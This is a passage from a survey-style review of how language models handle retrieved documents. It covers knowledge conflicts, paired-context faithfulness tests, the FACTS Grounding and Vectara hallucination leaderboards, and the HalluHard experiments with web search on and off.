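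| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% | 4 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 37.2% | 17 | 6 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 39.6% | 51.1% | 11 | 4 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 6.3% | 2.6% | 8 | 1 |

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly from memory, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People who read a sample of the passages found the supported answer in 95% of cases, so the passages were clear enough.

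Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. That holds for the counterfactual task, but the larger Llama 3.1 model did clearly better than the smaller one on the other two tasks. This is likely because larger models know more, which helps them notice when a fact is missing or disputed but also gives them more knowledge that can contradict a false passage.

A high rank on the counterfactual task doesn't always indicate careful reading. Phi-3-mini ranked first but almost never identified missing answers or disagreements between passages, so it may have repeated whatever answer the text offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on all three tasks, which is better evidence that a model can follow a text and still detect missing answers and contradictions.

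### When a contradiction is the true answer

Checking these answers against the passage alone would mark wrong ones as correct. For example, if a document gives the maximum dose of olanzapine as 45 mg and the true figure is 30 mg, an answer of 45 mg would pass.

| Reply | Label against the document | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum is 45 mg | Entailment | No |
| The maximum is 30 mg | Contradiction | Yes |
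| The document gives 45 mg, but the maximum is 30 mg | One claim entailed, one contradicted | Yes, both |
| The model declines to answer | No claims to label | – |

When ClashEval's document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus contradicted the document by keeping its answer in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 32.7%. GPT-4o looks much more faithful by contradiction rate, but it repeated almost twice as many false values. Training a model to contradict such passages less often would therefore train it to state more falsehoods.

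The effect reverses when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. An answer that contradicts the passage is then an error, and a lower contradiction rate means more true answers. Which case is more common depends on the quality of the documents. RAGChecker's noise sensitivity metric would catch a false value repeated from a passage, but only because it also compares the answer with a second text.

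### Should a model follow a passage it has reason to doubt?

The best argument for following the text is that someone who uploads a contract, a novel or a company's new travel policy wants to know what that document says, and a model's general knowledge may be irrelevant or out of date. People use retrieval largely to override outdated knowledge in the model. A reader can also check a faithful answer against the passage, whereas a correction from memory comes with no source. Bang and colleagues argue that models should be able to give answers consistent with the context even when those answers are inaccurate, and note that developers' emphasis on factual accuracy makes this harder. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them overconfident in their own knowledge and less faithful to context.

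The case against always following the passage is strongest when a search engine picked it, as in ordinary RAG. A user who asks for a maximum dose wants the correct dose, whatever the passage says. Wu and colleagues point to Google's AI search summaries, which recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages. They argue that a model should weigh a document against what it learned in training. If a model always follows its passages, anyone who can plant a web page can also control its answers.

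In many of these cases, the instruction determines whether the model should answer from the context or from memory. FaithEval's prompt restricts the model to the context, so answering from memory disobeys the user even when the answer is true. ClashEval's standard prompt has no instruction about which source takes precedence. Wu and colleagues also tried a strict prompt that forbade prior knowledge and a loose one that invited the model to use "reasonable judgment". With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the context less often, and its choice depended more on its confidence in its own answer.

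*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a larger effect in a newer model. Gemini followed the context about 96% of the time in one set of tests, but 11.8% when the prompt asked for its own knowledge. How often a model follows context therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

Under either position, a model can mention the conflict. It can report the document's figure, as instructed, and add that it differs from the usual one. For a drug dose, that seems clearly better than repeating or replacing the number without comment, though the note is unnecessary when the document is a novel.

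### What newer models do

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also tested whether confidence still matters. In a test spread over several turns of conversation, the models followed the context at these rates:

| Model | Low certainty | Medium certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |

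The pattern from ClashEval persists in Claude and GPT-5.5, but it depends on the set-up. In a single-turn version that only told the model what it had supposedly answered before, GPT-5.5 followed the context 98.2% of the time, and certainty made no difference.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) looks at whether models tell the user when a document conflicts with their remembered answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their remembered answers most often, and GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts much more than the other four models. When models adopted the document's answer, they most often did so without mentioning any conflict, which the paper calls "silent adoption". Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged the conflict and adopted the document's answer anyway.

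Gemini and the two open-weight models also noted conflicts more often in their reasoning text than in the explanation shown to the user, so someone who reads only the explanation would miss those warnings. Claude noted conflicts more often in the explanation. The psychology questions, which had the most plausible errors, misled the models most and prompted the fewest warnings.

Whether a model accepts a passage also depends on the passage's wording and the kind of fact involved. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, found that models accept evidence more readily when it appears in paraphrased versions than when it is repeated or given extra detail. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), context is least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute.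 This is a problem for retrieval because changing facts are a main reason to use it.

### Comparing answers under paired contexts

A single correct answer doesn't show that a model used its passage. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, proposed in October 2026 to judge faithfulness from two answers to the same question. One context, $c^+$, contains the fact needed. The other, $c^-$, is nearly the same text with that fact removed, blurred or replaced. The model passes only if it answers correctly from the first and abstains on the second:

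$$\text{strict accuracy} = P\left(\text{correct given } c^+ \text{ and abstains given } c^-\right).$$

A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. Keeping the question fixed also avoids a weakness of RefChecker, whose questions changed along with the context.

The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs, and Zhang and colleagues ran 39 open-weight models on it, all with instructions to use only the context. A selection:

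| Model | Correct with the fact present | Abstains with it missing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 78.4% | 82.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.5% | 77.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, no thinking | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 67.4% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |

Qwen3.6 27B with thinking was the most accurate of the 39 models when the passage contained the fact, but it also answered more than half of the questions whose passages lacked it. In 35 of the 39 models, answering without enough evidence was the more common fault. Within most model families, larger models gave the correct answer more often when the fact was missing, and those answers must have come from memory or a guess.

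One part of the benchmark repeats the knowledge-conflict test, with a true and a false version of the passage for each question. Llama 3.3 70B gave the answer the passage supported 86.4% of the time when the passage was true and 34.5% when it was false. The best of the 39 models reached 54.2% with false passages. Abstention explains little of the drop, since Llama declined only 13.8% of the questions with false passages. Many of its "wrong" answers were presumably true, but the scoring counts both true answers from memory and invented answers as wrong. Paired passages can therefore show whether an answer depends on the passage, but they don't establish whether it is true. The models tested also have at most 70 billion parameters and don't include the leading closed systems.

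### Training models to follow the passage

Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to T5's training data, and the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The change also helped the model with ordinary passages, raising its accuracy on new questions from 32.9% to 40.0%.

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built a much larger dataset of this kind, with 99,094 altered passages. Their software finds a name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it with another of the same type from a bank of 76,953. In one altered passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori rather than to Saint Bernadette. An AI research agent carried out the project and drafted the paper under human supervision.

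An automatic audit of 200 passages found no faults, but it checked only that the swap had taken place and the length was reasonable. One of the paper's examples describes a man born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another, the answer should be Sri Lanka, but the printed excerpt still names the Maldives. The software also leaves pronouns unchanged. Crude substitutions like these made early models appear to favour their memory over the passage. Ju and colleagues have not yet trained or tested a model on the data. A model that learned from it to accept such errors might also accept false claims planted on a web page.

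Paired training can make a model more accurate with false passages even when it sees none in training. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on paired factual questions, rewarding correct answers when the fact was present and abstention when it was missing. Its accuracy with false passages rose from 29.6% to 47.0%. The pairs were essential: when all the answerable examples came from one dataset and all the unanswerable ones from another, the model learned to recognise the dataset. It then declined 62% of answerable questions of one type and answered 63% of unanswerable questions of the other.

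### Passages that disagree with one another

Retrieved passages can also conflict with each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of knowledge conflict, alongside conflicts between context and memory and inconsistencies within memory. RefChecker's labels don't show when passages conflict, so a model that picks one side without mentioning the disagreement gets a perfect score.

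FaithEval's inconsistent task gives a model an original passage and an altered copy that supports a different answer, and marks the model wrong if it doesn't report the conflict. Given only one passage at a time, Command R answered 81% of questions correctly from the originals and 88% from the altered copies, but given both, it reported the conflict in only 44% of cases. Instructing models to look for conflicts also lowered their accuracy on ordinary, consistent passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

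Extra documents can reduce a model's reliance on a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o's adoption of false values fell from 58% to 38%. Claude Opus improved less, from 29% to 24%. When the main document was correct, the added documents lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 94% to 84%, a larger drop than GPT-4o's.

The right reply to a conflict depends on why the passages disagree. If one page is simply older, the model should usually give the newer figure, but if two critics disagree about a film, it should report both views. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts label the type of conflict in realistic search results and defined the desired behaviour for each type. Models often handled the conflicts badly. Prompting them to reason explicitly about possible conflicts improved their answers significantly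 but left many faults. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a similar prompt that tells the model to hedge and acknowledge differing views when writing reports from several documents.

In legal work, a model that chooses a side without mentioning the conflict could hide a dispute that matters to the case. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal use, includes FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent tasks in its tests. It compares the unanswerable task to abstaining when case materials are incomplete, and the inconsistent task to finding contradictions among retrieved documents.

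## FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard: answering from one accurate document

In everyday work, the text given to a model is usually genuine, unlike the text in studies of knowledge conflicts, where researchers insert errors on purpose. When a lawyer pastes in one contract or an analyst pastes in one annual report, no search step can return the wrong page. When RefChecker tested this setting, an average of 6% of the claims in an answer contradicted the text. Two public leaderboards cover the same situation with larger tests and newer models. Both belong to companies with a stake in the results: Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, and Vectara sells retrieval software.

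### How FACTS Grounding works

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding in December 2024. Each of its 1,719 prompts combines a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. They average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000, or about 20,000 words according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*. In one prompt, the user supplies an article about robots that clean skyscraper windows and asks how the robots work and what they mean for current window cleaners.

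The prompt writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The test therefore covers finding, summarizing and rewriting information, and models may do worse when they also have to calculate from a document. The documents come from the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new and that all leading models share this advantage. They published 860 of the prompts and kept 859 private.

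Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge every answer. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Two of the judges label each sentence, using three labels close to RefChecker's and a fourth for sentences that need no support, such as "Enjoy your fruit!" The final score merges contradictory and unsupported sentences, so the leaderboard doesn't show which kind is more common.

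If $g_{ij}$ is 1 when judge $j$ passes answer $i$ and 0 otherwise, the score for $N$ answers and $J$ judges is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{ij}\,e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is 0 for an answer that the judges disqualify as inadequate and 1 for any other.

One bad claim fails a whole answer, so a low score can go with a low error rate per claim.

### Faithful answers with nothing in them

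Without disqualification, a model could raise its score by being vague. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons its revenue fell in the third quarter. The model answers, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this answer, so a checker that only looked for unsupported claims would give it full marks, even though it doesn't give the reasons the user asked for.

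The judges therefore also decide whether each answer adequately addresses the request. If all three decide that it doesn't, the answer fails, however faithful it is. This rule lowered the average scores of the first nine models by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

Requiring all three judges to agree that an answer is inadequate probably catches only the worst cases. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers that people had assessed. Their reported error rates seem to mean that the judges individually missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate answers. If so, the combined rule must miss at least 81%. The researchers chose this lenient rule to keep the focus on grounding, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

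### New judges and lower scores

Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first leaderboard with 83.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview came last with 61.7%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a top score of 87.8%, for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind then replaced the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same prompts but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a revised judging prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on this version, down from 87.8% on the first. Scores from the two versions can't be compared, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had become less faithful.

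Grounding is now one of four tests in a wider suite, which Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced on 9 December 2025. The parametric test asks trivia questions that a model must answer from memory, the search test gives every model the same web search tool, and the multimodal test asks about images. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts data science competitions, runs the tests and holds the private questions. This is a selection from the 15 models in the first results:

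| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% | 66.2% |

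Knowing more facts and keeping to a document are separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on questions answered from memory and by 20 with search, but scored five points lower on grounding. The margins of error are too small to explain that drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored less than half as high as Gemini 3 Pro from memory, but about the same on grounding.

The judges make too many mistakes for the grounding column to show the true share of faithful answers. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 320 answers. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% of the answers that people considered fully grounded and accepted 51% of the rest. GPT-5 was stricter, rejecting 27% of the fully grounded answers and accepting 32% of the others. Averaged across the two judges, these rates would give a model that never departed from its document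 a score of only about 78%, and one that departed from it in every answer a score of about 42%.

o3 and o4-mini score below even that 42%, so the error rates can't be the same for every model. Judges probably reject an answer with five unsupported claims more readily than an answer with one. The leaderboard is better evidence of which models are more faithful than of how often each model fails.

The ranking may also be biased towards Google and OpenAI, which supply the judges and made all of the top four models. In the first version, judges rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than other models' answers. Correcting for a bias of that size wouldn't close the seven-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the low scores of GPT-4.1 and o3 suggest that GPT-5 doesn't favour every OpenAI model.

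GPT-5.2 led the grounding test in March 2026 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). This score is close to the estimated 78% ceiling, so the current judges may have little room left to separate the best models.

### The Vectara leaderboard before and after November 2025

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models on a narrower task: writing a short summary of one article using only the information in it. The company's own checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries counted this way.

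The original test used about 1,000 articles, mostly short. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which Vectara staff wrote with university researchers, gives their median length as 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. Models eventually did so well that their scores barely differed. On 12 August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates of 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on its high setting.

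In November 2025, Vectara switched to a new collection of 7,731 articles, each up to 32,000 tokens long, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex. One is a technical manual that explains which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up.

| | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Median of 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
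| Checker | HHEM-2.1-Open | Commercial version of HHEM |
| Example of a low rate | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.7% (August 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3% (November 2025) |
| Example of a higher rate among strong models | – | Gemini 3 Pro, 13.6% (November 2025) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10% on the new articles. Among these articles, rates were higher for complex ones than for simple ones, and generally rose with length. This supports Vectara's explanation that harder documents caused the increase. But the company also changed the checker and the prompt, which now includes the rule "Do not infer", so the documents may not account for all of the increase.

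Some of the effect of article length may also come from longer summaries, as in RAGTruth. The prompt allows a summary up to a fifth as long as the article, and HHEM classifies each summary as a whole, however many claims it contains.

The very low hallucination rates on the old leaderboard were probably underestimates. When *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested HHEM-2.1-Open on four sets of human-labelled summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, where guessing gives 50%. A checker can report a rate of 0.7% only if it almost never flags a faithful summary, so most of its mistakes on those articles must have been missed hallucinations. In a comparison of ten models on articles that are difficult for checkers, the old leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs differently from human annotators.

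Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports separately how many articles each model summarized. Its published top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles, which stops a model from climbing the ranking by refusing hard ones. A model can still climb by writing something vague or copying out a few sentences, because Vectara has no equivalent of the FACTS rule against empty answers.

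Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it offers both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. High hallucination rates are good for that business, and nobody outside the company can fully reproduce the rates because the articles are private. But its researchers have been open about HHEM's weaknesses, and the commercial interest gives Vectara no obvious reason to favour one outside model over another.

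### Do reasoning models depart from documents more often?

Much of the concern about reasoning models began when Vectara reported that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the long reasoning step. The first FACTS results fit this finding, with the only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, scoring about 62%, nine points below the next-worst model. On its new leaderboard, Vectara singles out "thinking" models for hallucination rates above 10%.

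Later FACTS results don't support a general rule that reasoning models do worse. o3 and o4-mini came last in December 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, came first. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning step. Even the old Vectara leaderboard included a counterexample, o3-mini, which had a hallucination rate of 0.8%.

The two leaderboards rank some models differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came third and fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding, but Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's top 25. This may be because Vectara bans inference, and a model that reasons at length about how the facts in an article connect may include one of those connections in its summary. Such additions could lower a model's score less on FACTS, where requests often call for some synthesis. The checkers could also explain the difference, since HHEM and the FACTS judges might score the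 same sentence differently.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training and age. Even GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which are closely related, have grounding scores almost 20 points apart. A fair test would give one model the same documents with its reasoning turned on and off. Zhang and colleagues did this in their paired-context experiment, where thinking made Qwen3.6 27B much less likely to decline when the passage lacked the answer. That is evidence of a real problem, but only in one model and on a different task. For full documents, the leaderboards show only that some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o-series on FACTS, add a lot of unsupported material and others don't.

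### What the remaining departures look like

Neither leaderboard reports how its failures divide between neutral and contradictory claims. I invented the summary sentences below to illustrate the usual kinds of failure. They are based on an article that Vectara prints as an example of simple text, in which a writer describes living with panic disorder.

| Departure | In the article | In the summary | Label |
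|---|---|---|---|
| Added background | A mention of the psychiatric manual DSM-5 | The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM-5 | Neutral (and true) |
| Merged facts | 2–3% of Americans have panic disorder, and 18.1% have some anxiety disorder | 18.1% of Americans have panic disorder | Contradiction |
| Stronger wording | A panic attack "typically" lasts less than 30 minutes | Every panic attack ends within 30 minutes | Neutral on a strict reading |
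| Inference presented as statement | The first attack came at 19, in a dorm room | The pressure of university caused the first attack | Neutral |

The same kind of departure from the document can get different labels. A summary saying that treatment had ended the writer's panic attacks would also be too strong, but would contradict the article because the writer still has them occasionally. A claim that merges facts can be neutral if the document doesn't rule out the combination.

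Inferences are the hardest claims to judge. A reader would reasonably conclude that someone living in a dorm room at 19 was a student. The 2005 definition of entailment allows that inference, but Vectara's prompt forbids it. A model can therefore break the instruction with a sentence that many checkers would mark as supported.

Human labels give some idea of how often the additions are harmless. FaithBench contains 750 summaries by ten models of 75 articles from the old Vectara leaderboard. Annotators labeled a claim "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or if neither the article nor general knowledge supported it.

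| Worst departure in the summary | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 53% |
| Questionable | 67 | 9% |
| Benign | 84 | 11% |
| None | 203 | 27% |

Only 15% of the summaries that departed from their source article did so just by adding harmless background. This figure doesn't describe ordinary summaries, because the researchers had picked articles on which automatic checkers disagreed. But it makes it unlikely that the models were mostly adding useful facts.

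### Hallucination or disobedience?

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD* that tests of this kind are "tightly entangled with instruction-following ability". If a model is told to use only the supplied text and adds a true sentence from memory, it has ignored an instruction but has not made anything up. They conclude that such tests may not cleanly measure how prone a model is to hallucinate.

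The objection is strong for neutral claims. The sentence about who publishes the DSM-5 would be welcome in most conversations and is an error only because the prompt forbids outside knowledge. Without such a restriction, models add a lot of outside information, as they did with Tao and colleagues' "tell me about" requests.

Many people who work with documents need a model to follow the instruction to answer only from the document. Someone who asks what a lease says about leaving early can't tell which sentences the model added from its training without rereading the lease, which the summary was meant to spare them. For these readers, it hardly matters whether such an addition is called a hallucination or a failure to follow instructions.

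The objection applies much less to contradictions. A summary that gives 18.1% as the rate of panic disorder misreports the article whether or not the prompt restricts the model to it. Fan and colleagues' own example of a hallucination is also a contradiction. A model described SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper the model cited requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

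Either leaderboard could separate the two failures with a small change. It could run the same documents with and without the restriction, report contradictions separately, and check whether the added claims are true. If a model added only true background, and stopped adding it when told to, that would show it can distinguish the document from its own memory.

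## HalluHard: the same models with web search on and off

The FACTS and Vectara leaderboards always supply a document, so they don't measure how models perform without one. For HalluHard, released in February 2026, Fan and colleagues ran two of the strongest models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, on the same opening questions with web search on and off. These conditions resemble RefChecker's noisy and zero-context settings.

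Web search lowered Opus's average hallucination rate across four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. It reduced some kinds of error much more than others.

### The questions

The 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research and medical guidelines (250 each) and coding (200). Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial legal research products. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had between 5 and 30. The model also wrote the medical questions from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which advises the health service in England. One of the medical questions asks how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer.

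Each conversation has three turns. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up. Only the opening question is sure to be the same with and without search, because the follow-ups can change with the model's answers.

Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. The model's citations therefore identify the text to check each claim against, even without search. In that setting, RefChecker had to rely on a single Wikipedia paragraph.

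The instruction to cite sources also makes the task harder than most everyday requests. A model without search has to recall a paper's title, authors and year as well as its findings, and a mistake in any of them can count against it. Search results supply those details, so the gap between the two conditions is probably wider than it would be for the same questions without a request for citations.

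### How the judge works

For the legal, research and medical questions, an automatic judge checks single claims:

1. A language model extracts the claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to the source. It skips uncited statements and expressions of doubt.
2. The software picks up to five claims at random from each answer.
3. For each claim, the judge searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and downloads web pages and PDF files.
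4. It keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all, and decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of these three subjects, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and subject.

Programmers rarely cite sources in code, so the judge reads each coding answer as a whole. It looks for nonexistent packages, installation commands that can't work, and calls to nonexistent functions. One example is `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible name for a function that the Python package pandas doesn't have. A single such error fails the whole answer.

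Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on content 87.9% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. On whether the source existed as cited, the judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time. SAFE, an older judge that uses only search-engine snippets, agreed with them on content 81.8% of the time. The sample is small, so the judge's lead over SAFE amounts to about seven claims.

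When checking content, the judge wrongly rejects some claims and wrongly accepts others. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should help a struggling student with guiding questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the sample questions aren't in the book, although the students who reviewed it had accepted it. In a legal answer, the judge accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks, but a human reader found that the rule went well beyond the cited opinion, which concerned the name "Fish-Fri".

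HalluHard's judge gives each claim a yes-or-no verdict. Its instructions treat content as unsupported if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or backs only part of it, so HalluHard counts neutral claims together with contradicted ones. An answer that reversed a paper's finding would count the same as one that described the finding correctly and added a true detail from elsewhere. The rates therefore measure how often a citation fails to back a claim, and the share of claims that are false must be lower, perhaps much lower.

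### Where search helped

The table gives hallucination rates as a share of claims for the first three subjects and as a share of whole answers for coding.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
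| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the research and medical questions, where Opus's hallucination rate fell by about 55 percentage points and GPT-5.2 Thinking's by about 24. Both models had also done worst on these subjects without web search.

The rate rose in two cases, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on coding. Both increases are small enough to be chance. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of about three points with 1,500 claims in each condition, or about five points with 600 coding answers. Claims from the same conversation also tend to succeed or fail together, which widens both margins.

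Another result suggests that the legal rates are unstable. Without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 28.8% of legal claims at its low reasoning setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, and there is no obvious reason for medium to be the worst. It is safest to conclude only that search failed to help in these two cases. This still matters because users who turn search on presumably expect fewer errors.

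The legal questions may have left fewer errors for search to fix, because many of them test settled rules that a model can learn from any textbook. One asks whether a court would admit testimony that a defendant, the night before an alleged assault, said he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Both models had their lowest hallucination rates for cited claims on these questions, though Opus still improved by 12 points with search.

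The coding results are harder to explain. Search lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate in all four programming languages, including from 30.0% to 11.3% in Python. Opus's rate rose in three languages and stayed the same in the fourth. A model with access to search does not have to use it, and Opus may rarely have searched before writing code.

Reasoning helped less than search. GPT-5.2 without its thinking step had an average hallucination rate of 58.8%, five points worse than with it, and most of that difference came from the legal questions. Thinking made little difference on medical guidelines (72.7% without, 74.0% with). DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse on average than its non-reasoning model. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers and cited more sources, so they had more chances to make a mistake.

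Only these two models ran with search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned for Gemini, and the developers of the open-weight models didn't offer built-in search. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so the results are better evidence about the kinds of error that remain with search on than about how often current products make them.

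### Source errors and content errors

A model makes a source error when it cites a work that doesn't exist or gets a real work's details wrong. Citing a real work that doesn't support the claim is a content error. A reader can catch many source errors by searching for the title online, but has to open the source and read it to catch a content error.

On research questions, web search removed most source errors. The source error rate fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

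These content rates overlap with the source errors. The judge's instructions tell it to fail the content of any claim whose source it couldn't confirm, since a work that nobody can find can't support anything. To isolate claims that misreport a real source, one can subtract the source errors from the total hallucination rate:

| Model | Wrong or missing source | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
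|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Web search barely changed the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims that misreport a real source. Almost all of the model's improvement on research questions came from citing fewer nonexistent works.

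That is slightly harsh, because search also gave the model many more real sources to misreport. Both models reported their sources more accurately with search. Among claims with a valid source, the share that the source didn't support fell from 74% to 24% for Opus, but only from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Some source errors are trivial. The judge rejected one citation because the answer gave a physics education article's pages as 637–644, while the publisher's record gives 637–645. A model that copies the reference from a search result will avoid this kind of error even if it never reads the article.

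### Papers that the model cannot open

Fan and colleagues trace many of the remaining content errors to PDFs. Most research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results. The models could see that a paper existed, and probably a few lines about it, but not its methods or tables. The judge could download and read the same file.

This is insufficient context as Joren and colleagues define it, but here the answer also cites the paper, so it appears to be based on the paper's text.

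The PDFs may also explain much of the difference between the two models. With search, Opus cited many more encyclopedic sources, and GPT-5.2 Thinking more often cited research papers. An encyclopedia article is an ordinary web page, so a model can read all of it. Opus's lower hallucination rate could reflect its choice of sources at least as much as careful reading. A researcher might still prefer the original paper, but a model's HalluHard score doesn't improve when it finds one.

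A search tool that passes the full text of PDFs to the model would probably remove some of these errors. It wouldn't remove all of them, since models with the whole document in their prompt still failed a sizeable share of the FACTS Grounding tests.

HalluHard's judge compares each claim with the source the model cites, which may not be the text the search tool put in the prompt. This makes the test slightly different from one of faithfulness to context. Suppose a search returns a news article that misdescribes a study, and the model repeats the description but cites the study. The claim is faithful to the context, but HalluHard would count it as a content error, as someone relying on the citation would want.

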